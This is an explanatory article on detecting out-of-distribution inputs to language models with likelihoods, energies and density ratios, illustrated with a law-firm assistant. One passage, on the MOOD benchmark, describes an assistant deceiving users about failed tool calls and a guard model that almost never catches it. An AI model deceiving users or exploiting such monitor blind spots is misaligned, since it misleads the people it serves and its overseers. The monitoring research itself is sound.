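# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to deployed language models with density ratios and energy-based models

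## What the detector has to decide

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as a set of familiar examples or from somewhere else. Researchers call the familiar source in-distribution (ID). A language model's inputs are texts, such as a user's question, a document, or the output of a program the model has called. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a detector as a function that gives each input a number, called the OOD score, and a threshold above which the detector flags the input. A higher score means a less familiar input, although some authors reverse the scale.

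Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a language model on English legal questions and answers and puts it on its website. The model then receives a question about how long whiplash lasts, a message in Swahili about an unpaid deposit, and a reply from the firm's case-law database that a fault has turned into broken markup. It will answer all three, but the quality of its answers is hard to predict. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, warns that even very large models can be confident and wrong on inputs far from their training data.

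*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MetaMath-7B, a model tuned to solve mathematical problems. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, the model replied that 30 states have them, divided 30 by 50 to get 60%, multiplied back, and concluded that the answer was 30. An operator who knew that the question was OOD could have refused it. In a system with several specialised agents, the operator could instead have sent it to a different agent, as Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) suggest in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*.

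### Which texts count as familiar

For a tuned model, "the training distribution" can refer to more than one distribution. The law firm has at least three to choose from, and its choice affects which of the morning's inputs count as out-of-distribution.

Probably none of the three inputs is OOD relative to the pretraining corpus, the web-scale text from which the base model learned language, since the web contains medical forums, Swahili newspapers and plenty of broken markup. All three are OOD relative to the fine-tuning data. The firm could also use a sample of last year's traffic that its staff have read and approved. The sample contains questions about whiplash, because the firm handles personal-injury claims, and messages in Swahili, because some of its clients write in it, but the staff removed nearly all the failed database replies. Only the broken markup is OOD relative to that sample.

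The operator has to choose among these, because no fact about the model settles which is right. The pretraining corpus is usually the least useful choice. Shaheen and Mendelson note that training on such broad data has blurred the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers must go to great lengths to restore a clear line. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a toy model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4. The model was trained one character at a time so that a misspelt word would be new to it.

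There is also a practical reason to prefer a narrower reference. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built MOOD, a benchmark whose reference is the data used after pretraining. They concede that some of their "unfamiliar" conversations probably have counterparts in the pretraining corpus. But they argue that a model learns most of its safety behaviour after pretraining, so the gaps that matter are those in the later data.

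*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes two ways an input can depart from the reference. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the model never learned. In a covariate shift, the form changes but the right answer stays the same. For a model tuned only on English legal text, the whiplash question is a semantic shift and the Swahili message about a deposit is mostly a covariate one. Li and colleagues point out that when the shift is covariate, an operator may well want the model to handle the input rather than the detector to flag it. In that case the firm should add Swahili to its reference.

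Feng and colleagues tested roughly this remedy. They machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and ran them through a monitor based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. The monitor combined a safety classifier with a measure of how far the model's internal activations on a conversation lay from those on the training conversations. At a threshold where it flagged 1% of the familiar safe conversations, it flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones. After the researchers added 20 Swahili samples to the reference set, it flagged only 7.6% and still caught as many unsafe conversations as before. The repair needs few samples, but somebody first has to notice the problem and confirm that the flagged texts are harmless. The researchers also tested only one language, which they had picked themselves.

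### Unfamiliar and unsafe

The Swahili conversations were OOD and safe. A conversation can also be unsafe without being OOD. A client who asks in polite English how to hide assets from a court has sent the firm a fairly typical legal question, so an OOD detector should not be expected to flag it. Guard models, which are classifiers trained on labelled conversations to predict whether a conversation is safe, are meant to catch such requests. Feng and colleagues phrase the two tasks as the questions "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?"

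Their case for using both rests on how guard models fail. In the benchmark's training data, calls to outside software always succeed and are labeled "safe". In one test set, the function is missing or the call fails, and the assistant deceives the user about it. The guard model caught only 0.6% of these conversations at the 1% threshold, apparently because it had learned that such calls are harmless. Adding the activation-based detector raised this to just 2.7%. Across the seven kinds of unfamiliar failure, the guard model caught an average of about 31% on its own and about 39% with two OOD detectors added. OOD detection therefore helps, but it does not replace the ability to recognize harm.

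Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, disagree. They treat safety as OOD detection. Their reference is about 40,000 acceptable prompts from three public instruction datasets, and anything far from it counts as a possible threat. They argue that an attack has to depart from ordinary language to work. On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive posts, their detector caught 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2.0% of the safe ones, whereas the best competing method flagged 75.2% of the safe ones. But the safe prompts came from the instruction datasets and the harmful texts from elsewhere, so a detector could do well on that test partly by telling social-media posts from instructions. The argument about attacks also does not cover the polite client with assets to hide.

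### Likelihood, energy and density ratio

To compare inputs with a reference, a detector needs some measure of how probable they are. Most language models supply one. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of these:

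p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text's likelihood is their product, 0.01. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes too small to handle, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the three-token text has a log-likelihood of −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.6 nats. A text that scores one nat higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. The calculation takes little extra work because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the standard training loss of a language model is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

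A more general way to write a distribution starts from an energy, a number E(x) that is low for probable inputs and high for improbable ones. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define the density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs (an integral, if the inputs are continuous). Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

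Suppose that only four inputs can reach the law firm's assistant, that the reference is the approved traffic, and that OOD inputs come mostly from people using the assistant as a free chatbot for medical advice. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Energy E | exp(−E) | p_in | p_out | p_out / p_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question | 0 | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Medical question | 2.08 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
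| Swahili message | 2.59 | 0.075 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| Broken markup | 3.00 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.5 |

The third column adds up to Z = 1.25, and dividing each entry by 1.25 gives p_in, the probability under the reference. The last column is the density ratio, which is an input's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another.

Z is quick to compute for four inputs. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) explains that for text, the sum runs over every possible sequence. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens. Autoregressive models avoid this sum because they normalise over the vocabulary at each step, so the probabilities of all sequences already add up to one. In energy terms, such a model has E(x) = −log p(x) and Z = 1. The drawback Dai and Du describe is that the model scores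 text through a chain of next-token predictions in a fixed order, instead of with one free-form function of the whole text.

A detector can often do without Z even when nobody can compute it. Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy gives the same order as ranking them by improbability. The same holds for a ratio of two energy-based models:

log (p_out(x) / p_in(x)) = E_in(x) − E_out(x) + constant

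The unknown constant shifts every score by the same amount, so the operator can absorb it into the threshold. This doesn't work for a conditional energy, such as that of an answer given its question, because Z then depends on the question and the scores of answers to different questions can't be compared directly. Z also complicates training, since most of the difficulty of learning an energy comes from having to avoid computing Z.

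### The best possible test

Ranking the four inputs by energy puts the broken markup first and the medical question third, while ranking them by density ratio puts the medical question first. The firm has to decide which ranking to use.

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed which rule works best when both distributions are known. Among all rules that keep the false positive rate (FPR), the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, within a given limit, the one that catches the most OOD inputs flags those where p_out(x)/p_in(x) exceeds a threshold. In the table, the medical question makes up 10% of familiar traffic, so if the firm tolerates an FPR of 10%, it can flag that question and catch 70% of OOD inputs. If it instead flags the two inputs with the highest energy, the Swahili message and the broken markup, it also flags 10% of familiar traffic but catches only 26% of OOD inputs.

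*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) adds a Bayesian version. If a share α of all traffic is OOD, the probability that a given input is OOD rises steadily with the density ratio, so setting a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to setting one on this probability. The probability also depends heavily on α. With α at 1%, the medical question, at a ratio of 7, has a probability of about 6.6% of being OOD, so even the optimal test would be wrong about fourteen times out of fifteen when it flagged an input with that ratio.

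### How researchers measure a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means OOD inputs tend to score lower than ID inputs. Zhang and Wischik note that the density ratio has the highest possible AUROC because it is the best test at every false positive rate. In the law firm's case, the density ratio has an AUROC of 0.90, and the energy alone has 0.86.

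Those two AUROC figures look close, even though one detector catches 70% of OOD inputs and the other catches 26% at the same false positive rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so researchers usually also report a measure at one fixed operating point.

One of these is the FPR at 95% detection, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as "what fraction of truly safe prompts are mistakenly flagged" when the detector must catch 95% of harmful prompts. To reach that rate, the law firm would have to flag everything except ordinary legal questions, which gives an FPR of 20% with either score. Li and colleagues use the same label, FPR@95, for a different quantity, the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it correctly accepts 95% of ID inputs.

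Feng and colleagues instead report recall at 1% FPR. They set the threshold so that 1% of safe, familiar conversations exceed it, and then measure the share of unsafe conversations above it. This is closer to an operator's situation, because setting the 1% threshold requires only familiar inputs, which the operator has, while setting a threshold for 95% detection requires a supply of OOD inputs. Even a 1% rate would raise 10,000 false alarms a day at a service that receives a million familiar messages daily.

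### What stands in for the unknown distribution

The law firm's table could include a column for p_out because its numbers were invented. A real operator knows something about familiar traffic but almost nothing about what else will arrive, so they can't apply the Neyman–Pearson test directly. Every method must substitute something for p_out. Zhang and Wischik call the substitute an OOD proxy (also known as an outlier proxy), and they show that many seemingly unrelated detectors differ mainly in which one they use. Some detectors use a second collection of real data, while others use corrupted copies of the ID data or the output length of a compression program. Zhang and colleagues use the language model as it was before fine-tuning.

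It is hard to decide how closely the proxy data must resemble the unfamiliar inputs it stands in for. In a small experiment with photographs from the standard CIFAR-100 collection, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on two familiar classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an "anything else" class containing cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since these look like cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. This was a small image model with a deliberately narrow proxy, and a broad collection of text should do better, but the firm still has to consider what its own proxy leaves out.

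A detector can't really avoid using a proxy. Flagging texts only because they have a low likelihood under p_in is equivalent to using a density ratio with a constant numerator, an idea that Zhang and Wischik trace to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. This assumes that an OOD input is equally likely to be any string of characters. The assumption is poor for text, because almost all such strings are gibberish and most of what strangers type into a legal assistant is not. Image detectors that make the same assumption have sometimes ranked OOD images as more familiar than the training data.

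## Why to compare two probabilities instead of using one

People relied on the constant proxy long before anybody called it one. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop considered a neural network that monitored the flow of oil through pipelines. Industry was slow to adopt such networks because it was hard to show that they would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. His proposal was to estimate the density of the training data, p_in(x), and to flag an input whenever

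p_in(x) < λ

The operator chooses λ so that most familiar inputs, say 95%, have a density above it. The network has seen few examples where the density is low, so there is little reason to trust its output there. For continuous inputs such as sensor readings or pixel values, p_in(x) is a probability per unit of volume, not a probability.

### The likelihood paradox

By 2018, neural networks could estimate densities for images such as photographs, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried Bishop's idea on photographs in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. This kind of network turns data into simple noise through invertible steps, so its density can be computed exactly. They trained Glow on one set of small images and measured the density it gave to another. The figures below are in bits per dimension, the negative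 base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | SVHN (house numbers): 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | MNIST (handwritten digits): 1.833 |

Both rankings are backward. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value gives the house numbers an advantage of about 3,300 bits per image. Bishop's rule would accept nearly all of the house numbers as in-distribution.

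The same thing happened with a model of celebrity faces, which gave house numbers a higher density than faces, and with a model trained on ImageNet, a broad photograph collection. It also happened with two other kinds of model, one of them autoregressive like a language model. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher density than house numbers. The highest-density inputs the researchers found for the CIFAR-10 model were images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

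These early experiments used small images and models that have since been replaced, but the backward ranking still occurs. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, report an AUROC of 0.046 for plain likelihood with CIFAR-10 as the reference and house numbers as the OOD images. It also occurs with text. Zhang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned mathematics model answered the question about power plants, treated posts from internet discussion groups as familiar and single sentences from film reviews as OOD. The likelihood from Llama 2 7B, an open language model, had an AUROC of 0.008, so reversing its ranking would have given an almost perfect detector.

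### Dense regions where no samples fall

One explanation is that density and probability come apart when inputs have many dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, that is, 1,000 independent bell-curve numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density is

log p(x) = −500 · log(2π) − ‖x‖² / 2

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. At the origin the last term is zero. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is close to 1,000, because each coordinate contributes 1 on average, and the last term is about −500. The origin is therefore about 500 nats denser than a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 units away from it, and in practice none ever lands nearby. The reason is volume. A thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r^999, so there is almost no room near the origin, and the high density there multiplies a volume close to nothing.

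Samples fall in the typical set, which contains the inputs whose negative log density is close to the average, the entropy. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers sit in a high-density region outside the typical set of CIFAR-10, like the origin for the Gaussian. They pointed out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it assigns them high density. Similarly, the clothing model assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but never generated one.

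Their 2018 paper had already found a reason why house numbers might sit there. Suppose that two sets of images have the same mean. To second order, the difference in average log density between an OOD set q and the training set p is

½ · Tr[ H · (Σ_q − Σ_p) ]

where H is the curvature of the model's log density at the mean, the Σs are the covariances of the two sets, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. For one restricted version of Glow, the researchers showed that the curvature is negative whatever its trained parameters. A set with a smaller spread then gets a higher density. House numbers had a total variance of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that the house numbers simply "sit inside" the animals and vehicles. The formula also implies that washing out an image's contrast should raise its density,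 and it did.

Text has no volume, but it has the same problem. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand flips is all heads, with a log probability of −511 nats. A typical sequence, with about 600 heads, has a log probability of −673 nats. Nobody will ever see the all-heads sequence, because its probability is still only about 1 in 10^222. Results usually have about 600 heads because vastly more sequences have that many. Similarly, a message that repeats one common phrase can be more probable per token than any real question a client has sent to the law firm.

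The density p_in(x) is still useful for detecting outliers, where a low value is a reasonable ground for suspicion. Zhang and Wischik distinguish this task from deciding whether an input came from another distribution. Inputs from another distribution need not be outliers.

### Long texts look improbable

For text, a more mundane cause is length. Every token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so long texts have low likelihoods whatever they contain. Suppose a strange message of 20 tokens has an average negative log-likelihood of 5 nats per token, and an ordinary client letter of 300 tokens has an average of 3. Their total log-likelihoods are −100 and −900, so any threshold between them flags the letter and passes the strange message.

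Length probably explains most of the 0.008 above, although Zhang and colleagues do not isolate its effect. Discussion-group posts are usually much longer than one sentence from a film review. When the OOD texts were whole film reviews, the same likelihood had an AUROC of 0.755. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens puts the law firm's two messages in the right order, at 5 nats per token against 3, but the other problems remain, because a repetitive message still has a high log-likelihood per token. The average is also noisier for short texts, which is one reason to test a detector on texts of matched length.

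### Densities depend on the encoding

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that Bishop's rule would be unsound even if somebody handed the operator the exact density. They start from a principle that is hard to reject. If two encodings of an input contain the same information, a detector with unlimited data should reach the same verdict on both. Densities violate this principle. When an invertible function f re-encodes the input, the density becomes

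p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|

where |det J(x)|, the Jacobian determinant, is the factor by which f stretches the volume around x. Stretching a region thins out its density and squeezing it does the reverse.

In a one-pixel example, brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Familiar images are mostly dark, with p_in(x) = 2(1 − x), and the OOD proxy is uniform, with p_out(x) = 1. The pixel is then stored as the square root of its brightness, roughly as many image files do.

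| | Dark pixel (x = 0.01) | Bright pixel (x = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| p_in, brightness | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| p_in, square root | 0.396 | 1.152 |
| p_out, brightness | 1 | 1 |
| p_out, square root | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| p_out / p_in, either encoding | 0.51 | 1.39 |

On the brightness scale the bright pixel has the lower density, so Bishop's rule would flag it first. On the square-root scale it would flag the dark pixel first, though nothing about the images has changed. The ratio stays the same because the re-encoding divides the numerator and the denominator by the same factor:

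(p_out(x) / |det J(x)|) / (p_in(x) / |det J(x)|) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any strictly positive density on a convex space, some invertible re-encoding produces any desired density ranking, provided the desired density values stay above some positive number. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a chosen familiar input and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality does not help, because it is also computed from the density. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels occupy such a small volume that their density equals that of the black ones, so density and typicality both miss them and instead flag a dark grey that a viewer could hardly tell from black.

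These re-encodings are artificial, since nobody designs image formats to fool a detector. Density may also work better on some encodings than on pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated the density of an image classifier's internal features. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the reference and the similar CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 0.731 with the two sets exchanged. In both experiments the likelihood ranked reference images above OOD images more often than not, but neither experiment used the house numbers that produce the reverse ranking in pixel space.

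The argument doesn't carry over directly to text, because a string has a probability rather than a density, and renaming strings one for one doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that text still involves arbitrary choices, since someone has to decide which strings count as different. If clients write the same legal phrase in eight equally common spellings, each spelling gets an eighth of the probability, which lowers its log-probability by about 2.1 nats. Merging the spellings in preprocessing reverses this drop. A ratio cancels it only if both distributions divide the phrase's probability among the spellings in the same proportions. The original argument applies in full to a detector that estimates the density of a language model's internal activations, because these are continuous.

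### Or the model is simply wrong

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject typicality as the explanation of the image results. They argue that house numbers could have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 only if that distribution could produce them. This seems unlikely, even with infinitely many samples, because CIFAR-10 consists of pictures of animals and vehicles. If it can't produce them, the true density of a house number is zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. With a perfect model, Bishop's rule would separate the two sets completely.

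If the distributions of familiar and OOD inputs overlap, no detector can separate them without error, even with a perfect model of the familiar distribution, p_in. A wrong model of p_in could also detect OOD inputs better than the correct one. If its density happened to be proportional to p_in(x)/p_out(x), where p_out is the distribution of OOD inputs, it would outperform p_in itself, because thresholding that ratio amounts to the Neyman–Pearson test.

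Models are easy to mis-specify. Suppose the data cluster tightly around −1 and +1 in equal numbers. The best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density peaks at 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that image models are likely to be mis-specified too, because images are so complicated.

Even a tiny error in a model can make it rank unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Glow takes about 2.06 bits per dimension, or 6,320 bits per image, to encode house numbers when trained on them. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 were perfect except that it put a millionth of its probability on house numbers, distributed as in the house-number model. The factor of a millionth adds 20 bits, so an average house number would take 6,340 bits, while an average CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,640.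 The model would therefore rank the house number as far more probable. Yet the error would add only about a millionth of a bit to the encoding of a familiar photograph, so no ordinary test on held-out familiar data would reveal it, and the model would generate a house number only once in a million samples.

The same calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle. If one real CIFAR-10 picture in a million were a house number, the true density would produce the same backward ranking. Comparing the true and fitted densities on the same OOD inputs would separate the two diagnoses. If the true density also ranks the inputs backward, the fault lies in Bishop's rule, and if only the fitted density does, it lies in the model. Researchers can run this test on synthetic data with a known density, but not on photographs, because nobody knows their true density. Nobody knows its entropy either,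 as the batch-normalization paper points out, so researchers can't check that a model's fit is close to perfect.

Indirect evidence is mixed on whether estimation error explains the gap. The gap persisted throughout Glow's training and in averages of several models, which is evidence against accidental error, although models of the same design could share an error. On the other hand, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) mentions certain energy-based models that give these images a lower likelihood, but adds that their densities away from the training data can be inaccurate. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, since any Gaussian noise on the images, however slight, makes both densities positive everywhere. *Resultant* (2024) called the causes unresolved, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still presents typicality and estimation error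 as competing explanations.

Estimation error seems the more natural explanation for house numbers and animals. In a law firm's traffic, however, the distributions plainly overlap, because the approved sample contains medical questions and most of the OOD inputs are medical questions too. Even a perfect model of the familiar traffic would rank some of those inputs wrongly, so the firm would still need a second probability for comparison.

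### Three repairs

Nalisnick and colleagues turned typicality into a test. For a batch of M inputs, it flags the batch as OOD if

| (1/M) · Σ −log p_in(x_m) − H | > ε

where H is the average of −log p_in over the training data. This catches likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. To set ε, the operator draws many random batches of size M from held-out familiar data, computes the left-hand side for each, and takes a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile. The procedure needs no OOD data.

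In 2019 the typicality test caught several of the difficult image pairs, but the results for a given pair varied drastically with the type of model. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) notes that performance falls noticeably as the batch shrinks to one input, and an assistant usually has to judge one input at a time. The test also misses any unusual input with an ordinary likelihood. In the Gaussian example, a point with one coordinate at 31.6 and 999 zeros passes because its squared length is about 1,000, the same as a typical sample's. For text of mixed lengths, a test on the total log-likelihood would mostly measure length.

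Serrà and colleagues took another route in 2019. They observed that complex images tend to get low likelihoods, and corrected for complexity with a file compressor. As Zhang and Wischik set the method out, and with the sign turned so that higher means less familiar, the score is

−log₂ p_in(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits. A flat-coloured image costs Glow about 1,810 bits. If a compressor needs 1,000 bits for it, the score is +810. A CIFAR-10 photograph costs Glow 10,640 bits, and if the compressor needs 16,000, its score is −5,360. (The compressed sizes are invented.) The flat image, which had the highest likelihood of all, is now the more suspicious of the two.

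Also in 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed dividing by a model of the background. They assumed that an input consists of a meaningful part x_S and a background x_B that are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_S) · p(x_B). They then trained a second model on familiar inputs that they had corrupted enough to destroy the meaning but not the background. Since both models should give the background about the same probability, it drops out:

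p_in(x) / p_bg(x) ≈ p_in(x_S) / p_bg(x_S)

For the law firm, the corrupted copies could be client letters with some of the words replaced at random. Suppose the background model's loss is 4.5 nats per token on any text. The log ratio, log(p_bg/p_in), is then 20 × (5 − 4.5) = +10 for the strange 20-token message and 300 × (3 − 4.5) = −450 for the ordinary 300-token letter. The strange message correctly scores higher, with no separate correction for length. The weak point is the corruption, which has to remove what distinguishes familiar texts and leave everything else unchanged, but nobody can tell by inspecting a text which part is background.

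### Each repair is a choice of proxy

The compression and background corrections are both density ratios with an outlier proxy in the numerator, so Zhang and Wischik object to calling the ratio a patch for a broken method. The table lists the proxies for these two detectors and several others.

| Detector | Implied outlier proxy p_out(x) |
|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | The same constant for every input |
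| Compression correction | Proportional to 2^(−L(x)), so inputs that compress well are likely |
| Background model | Familiar inputs with their meaning corrupted |
| Model of general data | A broad collection of real inputs |
| Local model | Inputs with familiar small-scale patterns but no familiar large-scale structure |
| Entropy of a classifier's label probabilities | Familiar inputs, reweighted towards those the classifier finds ambiguous |

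With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many strings of 300 tokens as of 299, so a constant p_out over all strings of up to 300 tokens puts nearly all its probability on the longest ones. Plain likelihood, which is equivalent to using this constant p_out, is the right test for a firm that expects OOD messages to be random strings of the maximum length. This is why it tends to flag long letters as OOD.

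Typicality fits the scheme too, though Zhang and Wischik do not list it. Järve and colleagues show that a detector based on p_in(x) alone is optimal only if p_out is the same for all inputs with equal p_in. A constant p_out meets this condition. So does a p_out that favours inputs with unusually high or unusually low likelihoods under p_in, which is what a single-input typicality test implicitly assumes. Neither assumption is very plausible for messages to a law firm, because two messages can be equally probable among clients while one is far more common among people looking for free medical advice.

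Almost any positive score s(x) becomes a density ratio if we define p_out(x) as proportional to s(x) · p_in(x). Zhang and Wischik do this for classifier entropy, and acknowledge that they know of no work on what the resulting distribution looks like. So being able to write a detector as a ratio is no evidence that it works. The framework is useful when somebody can draw samples from the implied p_out, or at least describe them, and compare them with the inputs the system is likely to get.

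No proxy works against every out-of-distribution source. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that practically any detector that gives each input a single number does no better than guessing on some other distribution, even if it uses the exact p_in. For example, suppose that clients ask the same question in a hundred equally probable wordings, and a script repeatedly sends only one of them. Each of the script's messages has the same likelihood as a client's, so a likelihood detector can't tell the script from the clients. A detector that catches the script loses some power against another source.

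The operator therefore has to say which OOD inputs matter. Zhang and Wischik do not settle how to find one proxy that works against many kinds of them. They report that, for images, a large collection of real pictures had worked better as a proxy than altered copies of the in-distribution pictures. They suspect this is because the real pictures had more in common with the OOD test sets. For text, the closest equivalent is the data used to pretrain a language model, which is why Zhang and colleagues put the pretrained model, without fine-tuning, in the numerator.

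## Scores from models already in hand

A firm that has tuned a language model already has both models needed for a density ratio. The tuned model estimates p_in, because tuning raised the probability of the firm's own kind of text, and the base model can serve as the outlier proxy. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model is fine-tuned on legal documents, and the ratio indicates whether a new document is a legal one. A firm that runs a classifier, such as one that sorts messages by department, can get a different OOD score from numbers the classifier already computes.

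### The base model against its tuned version

The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

OOD score = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)

Suppose the law firm's assistant receives two questions of 50 tokens each, with these invented losses in nats per token.

| | Base loss | Tuned loss | log p_base | log p_tuned | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a lease | 3.2 | 2.4 | −160 | −120 | −40 |
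| Question about a rash | 3.0 | 3.4 | −150 | −170 | +20 |

Tuning made the lease question much easier to predict and the rash question slightly harder, so the rash question gets the higher score. Features that make a text equally hard for both models, such as a list of rare surnames, cancel out. The calculation needs only the two models' losses, and Zhang and colleagues say it can be implemented in three lines of code.

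The operator has to set the threshold by looking at the scores of familiar texts, because zero is not a natural boundary. Light tuning may hardly change the model's predictions on text unlike the tuning data, in which case OOD inputs score close to zero and familiar ones well below it.

For most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A detector therefore needs only one copy of the weights and can switch between the two models by turning the extra matrices on or off. The tuning used only familiar texts, without class labels or OOD examples. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

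| Familiar texts | OOD texts | Likelihood | Scrambled-word background | Base-to-tuned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts) | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.008 | – | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.755 | – | 1.000 |
| ROSTD (requests to an assistant) | Other requests | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS (requests, five types) | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.993 |
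| CLINC150 (requests, 150 types) | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The perfect results on 20 Newsgroups are less impressive than they look, because earlier researchers had reached 1.000 on the SST-2 pair and 0.990 on the IMDB pair with RoBERTa, a much smaller model, by measuring distances between its internal representations without any tuning. The ratio also benefits on the SST-2 pair from the difference in length between posts and sentences. If tuning lowers the loss by 0.3 nats per token on all text, a 300-token post scores −90 and a 20-token sentence scores −6, so the sentence looks less familiar even though tuning helped both equally per token. The IMDB result suggests that length isn't the whole explanation, since those reviews are long too. But a firm whose clients often send one-line questions can expect false alarms on them unless it corrects for length.

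The requests to assistants are a harder test because the familiar and OOD texts are similar in form. On CLINC150, a threshold on the ratio that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 38% of the other. A method that used the 150 class labels did much better, with an AUROC of 0.982. On SNIPS, which has few classes, the ratio did better than that method, with an AUROC of 0.993 compared with 0.978. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the number of classes explains the difference. If the law firm's staff have already sorted its traffic into many topics, those labels are probably worth using.

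The scrambled-word column gives results for an older proxy. In 2020, Gangal and colleagues trained two small recurrent language models, one on familiar requests and the other, the background model, on random combinations of words from the vocabulary. Replacing this background model with a pretrained model improved all three results. However, the pretrained model was also far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proxy.

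Larger models seem to help up to a point. Jin and colleagues tried the base-to-tuned ratio with GPT-2 in 2022 and found it worse than their own method, which trains a network to give related texts similar representations. With Llama 2, the ratio beat that method on all three request datasets. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters didn't improve the AUROC on CLINC150, which was 0.917 for the smaller model and 0.915 for the larger one.

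### Misspelt spam

Spam filtering suits such a detector because a firm has plenty of ordinary mail but can't foresee what spammers will send. Zhang and colleagues tuned models on the legitimate messages in four public collections and treated the spam as out-of-distribution.

| Collection | Likelihood, 7B | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 13B | Ratio, 7B, with proxy tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS (text messages) | 0.960 | 0.866 | 0.810 | 1.000 |
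| SpamAssassin (email) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.941 | 0.998 |
| Enron (email) | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
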